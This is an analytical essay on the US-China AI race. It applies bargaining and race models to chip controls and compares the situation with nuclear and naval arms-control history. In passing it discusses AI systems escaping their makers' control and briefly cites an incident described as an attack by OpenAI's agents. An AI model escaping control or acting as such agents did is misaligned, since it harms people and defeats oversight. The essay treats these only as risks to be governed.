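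*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains when a closing window prevents a deal. The side that is temporarily strong could use its power now to lock in a share of future benefits. To dissuade it, the other side must promise at least as much. If power shifts far and fast enough, the side that was weak will want to break that promise later. The strong side foresees this, so it uses its power now instead of accepting the promise.

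The same logic applies to an AI race. Suppose that in each of two periods, the two countries have 1 unit of benefits to divide, such as wealth, security and influence. The leader is stronger in the first period and the rival in the second. If the leader races now, it secures 0.6 in each period, or 1.2 in total. The rival gets 0.2 in each period, and the race wastes the other 0.2.

If the leader waits, it will be able to claim only 0.15 in the second period. The most the rival can offer in the first period is the whole unit, which would give the leader

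$$1 + 0.15 = 1.15$$

This is less than 1.2, so the leader races. The rival ends up with 0.4, although it would have had 0.85 if the leader had accepted the whole first unit and waited. The rival would give the leader a little more to wait, but it has nothing left to give in the first period. Anything extra would have to come in the second period, when the leader could no longer force the rival to hand it over.

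More generally, let $r$ be what racing secures in each period and $w$ what a leader that waits can still claim in the second. The leader races if $2r > 1 + w$, which can be rearranged as

$$r - w > 1 - r$$

The left side is what the leader loses in the second period by waiting, here 0.45. The right side is the most the rival can add in the first period to compensate, here 0.4. If the leader's position declined more slowly and it could still claim 0.25 later, it would lose only 0.35, and the rival could compensate it. Whether the rival can compensate the leader therefore depends on how large and fast the decline is.

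An enforceable promise would also solve the problem. If the leader could count on getting 0.4 in the second period, 0.8 in the first would be enough to match the 1.2 it would get from racing. The rival would get 0.2 in the first period and 0.6 in the second, for a total of 0.8, twice what it would get from racing.

A deal is possible without enforcement if racing is dangerous to the leader itself. Suppose the danger cuts the value of racing to 0.4 a period, or 0.8 in total. The leader can claim 0.15 later without relying on anyone's promise, so getting 0.65 now is enough to match the value of racing.

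| Situation | Value of racing to the leader | Most the leader can get by waiting | Smallest first payment that prevents a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforceable promise | 1.2 | 1.15 | None is large enough |
| Enforceable promise of 0.4 later | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Shared danger, no enforceable promise | 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.65 |

If a disaster would leave everyone with nothing, a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 means a one-in-three chance of disaster. In this example, a chance of just over 4 per cent would be enough to make a deal possible, because 1.2 is so close to 1.15. If racing secured 0.8 a period instead of 0.6, the chance would have to be about 28 per cent. A leader that expects to win almost everything will therefore accept a much higher risk of disaster.

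### What the example leaves out

The case for racing depends on turning a temporary lead into a lasting one. The leader in the example can keep its 0.6 in the second period, but a seven-month lead in AI models does not guarantee that the advantage will last. If the rival caught up anyway, racing would bring 0.6 now and 0.15 later, a total of 0.75, and the leader would do as well by accepting 0.6 now and waiting.

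The example also assumes that the rival can hand over the whole first unit. Beijing cannot transfer most of its security or influence to Washington, so it has less to offer than the rival in the example, and the commitment problem is worse.

Offering China chips in exchange for an agreement could also speed up the shift in power. Powell shows that bargaining over things that affect future strength can break down in the same way as bargaining during a shift that neither side controls. If selling China chips as part of the deal cut Washington's second-period claim from 0.15 to 0.05, the most Washington could get by waiting would fall to 1.05. Renting out computing time would do less harm, since the United States could stop it.

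Both sides in the example know all the numbers, but real governments do not, and they cannot reliably learn them by asking each other. Fearon shows that a statement a government can make without giving anything up should not change a rival's behaviour, because the government would make whichever statement helped it most. German leaders dismissed Russian warnings for this reason in July 1914. Officials in Beijing view American statements about the danger of AI with the same suspicion. An action that requires a sacrifice, such as admitting foreign inspectors to data centres, would be more convincing.

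Sharing the truth can also weaken the side that shares it. According to Fearon, Japan could not have shown Russia in 1904 how well prepared it was without revealing plans its success depended on. An AI company might similarly have to reveal how an unreleased model works to prove what it can do.

Even complete information would not always prevent conflict. Powell observes that states sometimes fight because they have learned what their opponent wants and would rather fight than accept it. Separately, he says, the cost of maintaining defences indefinitely can lead states to fight. A government that expects to spend decades enforcing chip controls and defending a narrow lead may prefer to gamble on one decisive effort.

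The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it has only two periods and the rival therefore loses nothing by breaking its promise at the end. If the two countries expected to trade, share safety research and renew the agreement for many years, a country that broke the terms would lose those later benefits. The prospect of losing them would be a weaker deterrent if either government expected AI to settle the contest soon.

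### What race models add

The example assumes how dangerous a race would be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) derives the danger from the competitors' own choices. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is $1 - s$, where $s$ is the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival wins safely, where $e$ measures the enmity between the teams.

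Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level lower than $s - \Delta$, so winning is worth at most $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

$$s - \Delta \le s(1 - e), \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

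The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity ($e = 1$), it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.5 reduces that chance to 60 per cent.

The result gives some support to both camps. A longer lead lets the leader be more careful, as Anthropic argues, but so does a less hostile relationship. Chip controls may increase both the lead and the enmity, $e$. If they raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and $e$ from 0.5 to 1, the leader would be no more careful than before.

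Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. So if inspectors revealed that two countries were almost level, and no agreement restrained either of them, both would have more reason to take risks.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous too. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, quotes an exception in which adding teams can make the race safer. This can happen when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough compared with risk-taking. Ding cites this to question whether a large American lead would produce safer AI. But the passage is about the number of teams, and in the two-team case above a longer lead reduces the danger.

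In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study races in which states can gain performance by giving up some safety, and an accident would harm others as well as the state that caused it. This shared danger does not guarantee that states will be careful enough, because each would gain most of the benefit of winning but bear only part of the harm from its own carelessness. The danger therefore helps only to the extent that a government treats it as a reason not to race. A warning that everyone could die may have less effect on a government that thinks its rival is the one likely to cause the accident.

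Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. Supporters of racing want the United States to build it first because they believe it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if it would, rivals would have a strong reason to attack before it was finished. An AI system powerful enough to defeat a hostile state might also be too powerful for its makers to control. If they did control it, they would hold more power than a democracy could easily check.

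Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only because it fears that the other will. For example, suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone 2, a race by both 1, and restraint while the other races 0. If $p$ is the probability that the other country will hold back, restraint is worth $3p$ and racing is worth

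$$2p + (1 - p) = 1 + p$$

Restraint is better when $p$ is more than one half. Verification would help by raising $p$, even if neither government became more generous.

The ranking of these outcomes is the weak point. If American leaders believed they could build superintelligence safely and that China could not stop them, they might value racing alone at 4. They would then race even if they were certain that China would hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* is a strong reply to people who expect superintelligence to be decisive but give little thought to controlling it, and a weaker one to the Foundation for American Innovation, which aims to win customers.

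### Sabotage and attack

A country losing the race can also try to stop it by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a state's bid for AI dominance to provoke sabotage. Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments build data centres far from cities and clarify how they would escalate.

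In the two-period example, the threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing. Suppose sabotage has a one-in-ten chance of success and would leave the leader with only 0.15 in each period. The expected value of racing is then

$$0.9 \times 1.2 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 1.11$$

This is less than the 1.15 that the leader could get by waiting, so a deal becomes possible without an enforceable promise. Governments could also threaten sabotage against a country that broke an agreement. Barnett considers military force a possible last resort, but warns that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it.

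Deterrence of this kind works only if governments can see what their rivals are doing. They would notice a huge new data centre, but might not realise that an existing one had begun to automate AI research. If that research then made rapid progress within weeks, they could find out too late. Destroying the data centre might not destroy the AI model, because developers could keep copies of its weights elsewhere. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government might also mistake ordinary commercial expansion for a bid for dominance and start a war between nuclear powers.

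The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of the commitment problem. The state about to win could promise not to dominate other states, but they would have no way to hold it to that promise afterwards.

China could therefore face a closing window of its own. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything humans can. Beijing's aim would be to act before the American advantage became durable. The warning is about incentives and isn't evidence that Beijing plans to do any of this, but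 it identifies a risk of successful chip controls. In Rhodium Group's enforcement scenario, the compute gap keeps growing until 2030 if Chinese production increases slowly. China's chance to act would then be shrinking, and the promises that needed enforcing would be American.

### Four beliefs that divide the camps

Most of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about whether a small lead is decisive, how dangerous racing is to the racer, whether governments can verify that promises are kept, and which window is closing.

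Rhodium Group considers the effect of a lead the fundamental question. Full recursive self-improvement might give the first country to achieve it a decisive lead, or its effects might appear gradually. Anthropic expects rapid effects and argues that a government could put a new AI capability for drone swarms or finding software vulnerabilities into military use in weeks. In ChinAI, Ding replies that general-purpose technologies have never spread that fast. He studied more than ten of them and found that each took a long time to affect national power. Electricity, for example, changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software without writing any of the code, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up their AI agents' poor work.

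These examples are good evidence about factories and armies, which have to reorganise before they can use a new technology, but weaker evidence about AI research, because the laboratory that builds a model can use it immediately. Cyberattacks also need no new factories. Anthropic warns that China would have been the first to find and exploit weaknesses in American infrastructure if it had built a model like Mythos first. Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that many of the systems Mythos examined for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, were fairly secure.

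Ding also mocks the habit of placing transformative AI two years in the future. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's paper now gives 2028. The criticism is only partly fair, since Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the critical period would be 2026, 2027 or, at the latest, 2030. But the date is very important to the case for chip controls. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, the benefits of the controls shrink and their long-term drawbacks, such as an independent Chinese chip industry, matter more.

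People who agree that a lead would be decisive may still disagree about how dangerous it is to race for it. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, where Amodei warns that AI could escape human control when he discusses safety but treats the same technology as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. Both claims can be true, because a government might control its AI well enough to win a war and then lose control of a later model. But anyone who counts the full benefit of winning should also count the chance that the winner's own system causes a disaster.

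In February 2025, Amodei said that only a truly convincing demonstration of danger could make two competing superpowers restrain themselves, and that anyone who wanted a pause should start by producing one. By September 2026, he had come to think the attack by OpenAI's agents was reason enough for the industry to slow down and for the US government to seek coordination with China. The incident may not meet his earlier standard for governments, because it caused little damage and did not stop Chinese state media from suspecting his motives.

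The third belief, about verification, determines whether someone would rely on the rival's later promise. Amodei expects evaluators inside American companies to make limits on those companies verifiable, but thinks verification would be a serious difficulty in any agreement with authoritarian governments. People who share his doubts can still support limits that are easy to check, such as a cap on the size of data centres. They have much less reason to support limits on research, which inspectors could check only by following what scientists and their AI systems were working on.

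Supporters of racing mostly fear the end of the window of advantage, which would leave the United States negotiating on worse terms. Supporters of an early agreement share that fear, but they also fear the end of the window of control, after which nobody could enforce any terms. Domestic Chinese production is unlikely to erode the compute gap much before 2028, while the stock of chips without tracking features grows every year. This difference in timing favours early work on verification, even for people who want to keep the American lead.

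### Where the advocates stand

| Advocate | What a lead would bring | Greatest concern about time | Preferred course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | World markets and faster innovation | Chinese firms learn to make competitive chips in volume | Innovate faster and spread American AI |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Great military and political power | The American lead disappears | Keep chip controls, slow down within the lead, seek coordination |
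| Institute for Progress | Time to manage automated research | Capabilities outrun oversight | Extend the lead and prepare verification with China |
| Barnett; Scher and colleagues | Little protection from dangerous AI | Governments lose the means of control | Prepare for or conclude an agreement between rivals |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Dominance, which rivals would try to prevent | A bid for dominance provokes an attack | Deter such bids and stay competitive |
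| ChinAI | Gradual gains that depend on adoption | Doubts the short deadline | Give more weight to the long-term costs of controls |
| Huang | A commercial advantage | China becomes self-reliant | Keep selling chips |

David Sacks's position is harder to classify. His remark that "every month counts" implies that a small lead is decisive. But 80,000 Hours points out that as a White House adviser he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Someone who believed that each month mattered would normally want China to have fewer chips. His policy makes more sense if he expects a long commercial contest, in which case American developers could spend a few months on safety work without falling decisively behind.

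People who doubt that a lead brings dominance disagree about policy. Bauschard asks what a country would lead in, since one could have the best model while another had more robots, factories and engineers. A model cannot produce drones without minerals, components, energy and trained workers. He still wants the United States to keep up with China in AI and maintain strong defences. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is more critical of the chip controls and says that their supporters never specified the advantages of reaching AGI first. Huang would sell China more chips.

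Amodei and Anthropic would keep the US lead and use it in negotiations. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. According to Bauschard, Amodei wrote in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. In *2028*, Anthropic argues that safety talks are most promising when the United States has a large advantage. That would give Washington more to offer and more to threaten with.

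A larger lead could also make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose it raised what racing would secure from 0.6 to 0.7 a period, and what the leader could claim after waiting from 0.15 to 0.3. Racing would then be worth 1.4 and waiting at most 1.3. The shortfall would double from 0.05 to 0.1, so the leader would need an enforceable promise even more. Ding warns that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China, especially if governments later wanted to use verification features in the chips, but he accepts that the controls might still be justified. Anyone who wants to extend the lead and then negotiate should build the means of verification at the same time, because a larger lead cannot make Beijing's later promises more credible.

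## What earlier leaders did with temporary technological leads

Governments have had to decide before what to do with an advantage they expected to lose. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb on certain conditions, but the Soviet Union refused. Around 1970 the United States chose to deploy missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads rather than seriously seek a ban, and the Soviet Union later copied them. The leading power reached agreements with its rivals in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, partly because neither treaty required anyone to admit foreign inspectors.

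### The Baruch Plan

When the Second World War ended, only the United States could make atomic bombs, and its officials disagreed about how long that would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, had predicted in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected it to last much longer because he believed that the Soviet Union had too little high-grade uranium and could not quickly learn to use poorer ore. Many other officials shared his confidence, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Military planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably survive until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

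In March 1946 a group of advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer completed the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought that inspectors alone could not stop a determined government. Under their plan, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, so any such plant in national hands would itself be a violation. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory. The United States would hand over its information, plants and bombs in stages.

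Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, made the plan harsher before he presented it to the United Nations on 14 June. He left mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted swift punishment for violators, no Security Council veto over atomic matters, and inspections that would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. In his speech, which the American Institute in Taiwan reproduces, Baruch said that a country needed "a guarantee of safety" before it gave up "winning weapons".

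Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons outright. Governments would destroy their stocks within three months and punish violators under their own laws. Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946) quotes him as wanting to keep the veto "in any circumstances".

The two plans put disclosure and disarmament in opposite orders. If the Soviet Union revealed its uranium and atomic plants first, the United States would still have its bombs and could abandon the agreement but keep the information. It would also know where to strike if it decided to destroy the Soviet programme. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, it would lose its monopoly within three months and have little way of knowing whether Soviet scientists were still working on a bomb. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared Baruch's demand to making a card player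 show his only two cards before the other side decided whether to continue the game.

In theory the two governments could have taken turns, with the United States destroying a few bombs each time the Soviet Union revealed some of its plants. This would soon have shown Moscow how small the American arsenal was. In January 1946 the United States had only about seven bombs, although some of its own war planners assumed 196. Taking turns would also have favored the United States, which could build more bombs if the deal failed, while the Soviet Union could not make its plants secret again.

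The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), cabled that Gromyko's plan was "thoroughly disingenuous" and obscured the basic issue, inspection. At the end of July Gromyko told a private UN meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended the plan. The number of nuclear weapons in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

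*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that researchers tend to take the Baruch Plan's failure as a warning. However, it is weak evidence that such offers always fail, and a poor test of what a fairer offer to a less determined rival could achieve. Stalin fully committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were so many obstacles that even better-run negotiations would probably have failed.

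American overconfidence discouraged both bargaining and force. Officials who expected a long monopoly saw little reason to give it up in negotiations. Several generals and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, but officials who thought Soviet scientists were years away felt no need to hurry. An attack would also have been difficult, because the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, poor intelligence about Soviet sites and a public tired of war.

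### Multiple-warhead missiles

In the late 1960s the United States led in MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. It first tested them in August 1968, and the Soviet Union did not begin testing its own until the summer of 1973. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, reconstructs the American decision on MIRVs from US archives and considers it a mistake.

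Missiles that carry several warheads make it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fired everything would destroy only 500 silos, leaving itself with no missiles and its enemy with 500. With three warheads per missile, it could target all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. Each side then has to fear that the other will fire first in a crisis.

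The American government nevertheless had reasons to deploy MIRVs. The Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow, which many warheads arriving together could overwhelm. Extra warheads were also cheaper than extra missiles, whose number the United States had capped. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to regain some of the superiority the United States had lost as the Soviet arsenal grew. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last throughout the new five-year arms agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs.

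Officials also presented the missiles as something to bargain with. The Stimson Center quotes 1969 testimony by John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, who called the missiles a hedge that could become "the subject of proper negotiations" if the Soviet Union turned out not to be defending its cities.

Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, wanted to negotiate before the missiles were ready. In 1969 he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop adding missile launchers and missile defences, and stop testing MIRVs (missiles that carry several separately targeted warheads). His agency warned that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads at American silos. The US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a halt in testing would rely on trusting an unpredictable adversary.

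A ban would have been much easier to verify before the tests were complete. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, but once a country had tested the missiles, nobody could count the warheads inside without opening them. By June 1969 the United States had tested its land-based version seven times and planned another 21 tests within a year. It finished testing in the summer of 1970, so the opportunity for a simple test ban lasted about two years.

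Nixon did not let Smith propose his freeze. In April 1970, under pressure from Congress, American negotiators offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, and demanded on-site inspections. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment, but not testing, with no inspections. Each side's proposal would have allowed the work that side still needed to do. Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed the American offer to be unacceptable. An outside committee advising Nixon believed that US intelligence could monitor a ban without on-site inspections.

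The American advantage was short-lived. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers, which seemed tolerable while only American missiles carried several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs). The Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs in 1974. By then Kissinger was trying to limit them, but he had little to offer in return. One American proposal would have stopped Soviet tests of MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. Kissinger privately called it "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". At Vladivostok in November 1974, the two countries tentatively agreed that each could have up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads.

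Shortly afterwards Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970 (Arms Control Wonk, *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, 2009). He later joined calls to remove multiple warheads from missiles (Los Angeles Times, *Kissinger the Revisionist*).

His regret does not prove that a ban was possible. Soviet negotiators did not raise it in the exploratory talks of 1969, and Kieninger accepts that nobody knows whether they would have agreed to Smith's freeze. Soviet leaders might also have wanted to test the missiles themselves before giving them up. The case against the decision is that the United States never made a serious offer during the years when a ban would have been easiest to check. Waiting also weakened Foster's argument about bargaining, because by the time the United States wanted to trade the missiles away,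 its armed forces depended on them and the Soviet Union was close to having its own.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Fifty years earlier, the United States had used a lead differently. In 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which would have given it perhaps the most powerful navy in the world. American shipyards could have finished them, but Congress grew more reluctant to pay after the First World War, and Britain and Japan were also planning large new ships.

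Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by naming the ships that each navy should scrap. The American list had 30 ships totaling about 846,000 tons, half of them unfinished. The treaty of February 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. All five countries also agreed to build almost no new ships of these types for ten years.

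Britain was heavily in debt after the war and could not easily outbuild the Americans, so equality with them was a reasonable bargain. Japan was already spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, judged that Japan would lose a building race and that a navy 60 per cent the size of America's was better than the smaller one it might end up with otherwise.

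Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 per cent. In return for Japan accepting less, the United States promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain made a similar promise about Hong Kong. An American fleet would then have to cross the Pacific without strong bases near Japan, so a smaller Japanese fleet could still defend its home waters. Hughes also knew that Tokyo would accept 60 per cent if it had to, because American codebreakers had secretly read Japanese telegrams.

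The treaty needed no inspectors. It named the 70 large ships that the five navies could keep, and governments had to report the size and construction dates of any replacements. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. A ship's exact weight was easier to lie about, and Japan and Italy later built cruisers that were heavier than they admitted.

The treaty's main gap was also in its rules on cruisers. It limited each one to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, so navies began competing to build cruisers of the largest permitted size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, set limits on them, but many Japanese officers saw the unequal ratios as a humiliation. These officers gained influence as Japan turned to military expansion after 1931.

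The United States let its fleet fall well short of the limits while Japan built nearly all it was allowed. Japan demanded equality in 1934, failed to get it, and gave the two years' notice required to leave the treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and the next year Japan began to build *Yamato*, a battleship far larger than the treaty had allowed.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the most expensive warships for almost 15 years, which was a considerable success, but it did not solve the commitment problem. Japan kept to the main limits as long as its leaders preferred them to an arms race, and it faced no penalty when they changed their minds.

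### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

By 1963 the United States had roughly six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. Open-air tests had spread radioactive fallout around the world, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to limit testing, but they disagreed about inspection. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans asked for seven visits a year to suspicious sites. Khrushchev, who suspected spying, would accept only two or three.

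In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests. Each side could detect the banned tests without entering the other's territory. Aircraft could collect radioactive particles, for example, and the United States was about to launch satellites that could spot nuclear explosions.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that August that the treaty would prolong American technological superiority. Underground tests were more difficult and expensive, and the United States had more experience of them, so he expected the ban to slow Soviet progress. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were less confident. They thought the Soviet Union was ahead in the largest bombs and could use underground tests to catch up in smaller ones. They judged the political benefits worth the risk,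 but only if the United States kept testing underground, maintained its laboratories, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and improved its means of detection. The physicist Edward Teller opposed the treaty because he thought it would hold back American missile defences.

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Approval required two-thirds, so the treaty would have failed if 15 supporters had changed sides. McNamara's argument and the Chiefs' conditions probably reassured some senators who had little interest in disarmament. But fear of fallout and strong public support also mattered, and the experts disagreed about whether the ban would preserve an American lead. Belief in the lead probably made the treaty easier to pass without being the main reason it passed.

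McNamara argued publicly that the treaty would keep the Soviet Union behind, so Soviet leaders could learn of his reasoning, but they still ratified it. The treaty let them continue testing underground and did not require them to admit inspectors. Khrushchev also had his own reasons, including his quarrel with China, which was working on its first bomb. The episode suggests that a leader can defend an agreement at home as a way to stay ahead without necessarily driving the rival away.

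The treaty did little to preserve the lead. Both countries conducted most of their nuclear tests after 1963, underground, and developed the small warheads that multiple-warhead missiles needed. By 1969 the Soviet Union was close to parity in long-range missiles. The treaty did end American and Soviet atmospheric tests, although France and China continued theirs for years.

### What separated agreement from failure

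These four cases cannot establish a rule, because they are too few, they were picked for their resemblance to the chip debate, and each outcome had many causes. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the struggle over atomic control is in a sense a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed how it ended. They recommend studying how people made their decisions rather than relying on the outcome.

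| Case | Could each side check the terms? | Did the terms fix an unequal position? | Did the rival expect to catch up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Mostly, for large ships | Yes, openly | Not through a building race | Main limits lasted until 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Only with intrusive inspection | Yes, until the last stage | Yes | No agreement; Soviet bomb in 1949 |
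| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes, without entering the other country | Not formally; Americans disagreed about the effect | Yes, and it could still test underground | Treaty lasted; underground tests continued |
| Ban on multiple warheads, 1969–70 | Test flights yes, finished missiles no | A test ban would have, once American tests were complete | Yes | No ban; Soviet deployment in 1974 |

Both treaties mainly covered activities a rival could observe from outside. The 1963 negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which they could not verify to both sides' satisfaction. This is an argument for starting AI agreements with large data centres and leaving algorithmic research for later.

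The weaker side was more willing to accept unequal terms when it expected to do worse without a deal. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American limit because it feared ending up with even less. In 1964, the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to freeze nuclear arsenals because it was behind and the freeze would have kept it there. According to Kieninger, Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only after they had reached parity.

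Chinese leaders' own forecast for their chip industry may therefore matter more than the present compute gap. If they shared Epoch AI's modest forecast, they would have some of Katō's reasons to settle early. But Kyle Chan describes their growing confidence in Chinese chips, which suggests that their view of their own position is closer to that of Soviet leaders in 1964.

Each agreement also shifted competition to areas it did not limit. Navies built cruisers after 1922, both superpowers tested underground after 1963, and the 1972 agreement capped missile launchers but not the warheads on each. Gerard Smith had warned in 1969 that partial limits "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". A cap on training compute would probably lead developers to work harder on algorithms and to give finished models more compute for reasoning.

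### How chips differ from bombs and battleships

The officials who agreed to limit navies in 1922 could list every large warship by name, and the first atomic arsenal was tiny. An agreement on AI chips would come after millions had already been sold, some to unknown places. China already has many American chips, whereas the Soviet Union had no American bombs in 1946.

Private companies make and sell AI chips. A government that scraps a battleship gives up its own property, but a limit on chips costs manufacturers and their customers money, and they can lobby against it. The chips' commercial value also helps in negotiations. The United States could not safely have sold the Soviet Union a few atomic bombs as a reward for accepting inspectors, but it can rent computing power to China.

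The same chip can run a harmless chatbot or help train a dangerous model. Oppenheimer's group faced a similar problem with reactor fuel. They hoped to make uranium or plutonium very hard to use in a bomb, but still useful for generating power, by mixing in another isotope, a process called denaturing. The idea was speculative and never worked as they hoped. An agreement that depended on unproven meters inside AI chips would carry a similar risk.

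High-grade uranium was the closest equivalent to a chip chokepoint in 1946. The United States was secretly trying to monopolise the world's supply, and Groves wrongly counted on a Soviet shortage. The most advanced lithography machines are probably harder to replace than ore, because building one takes thousands of specialised parts and decades of experience. Still, American officials overestimated their lead because they misjudged how quickly a determined government could get around a shortage, and today's officials could make the same mistake about Chinese memory or chipmaking equipment.

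Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons become less valuable to a country once it has enough to retaliate after any attack. That made it easier for the superpowers to accept equal limits. AI has no obvious level at which more capability stops being useful, so neither the United States nor China may ever feel that it has enough. People had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki before diplomats began to negotiate, whereas AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster. Zaidi and Dafoe think conditions are better today in other respects, because the great powers know more about each other than they did in 1946 and their interests conflict less completely.
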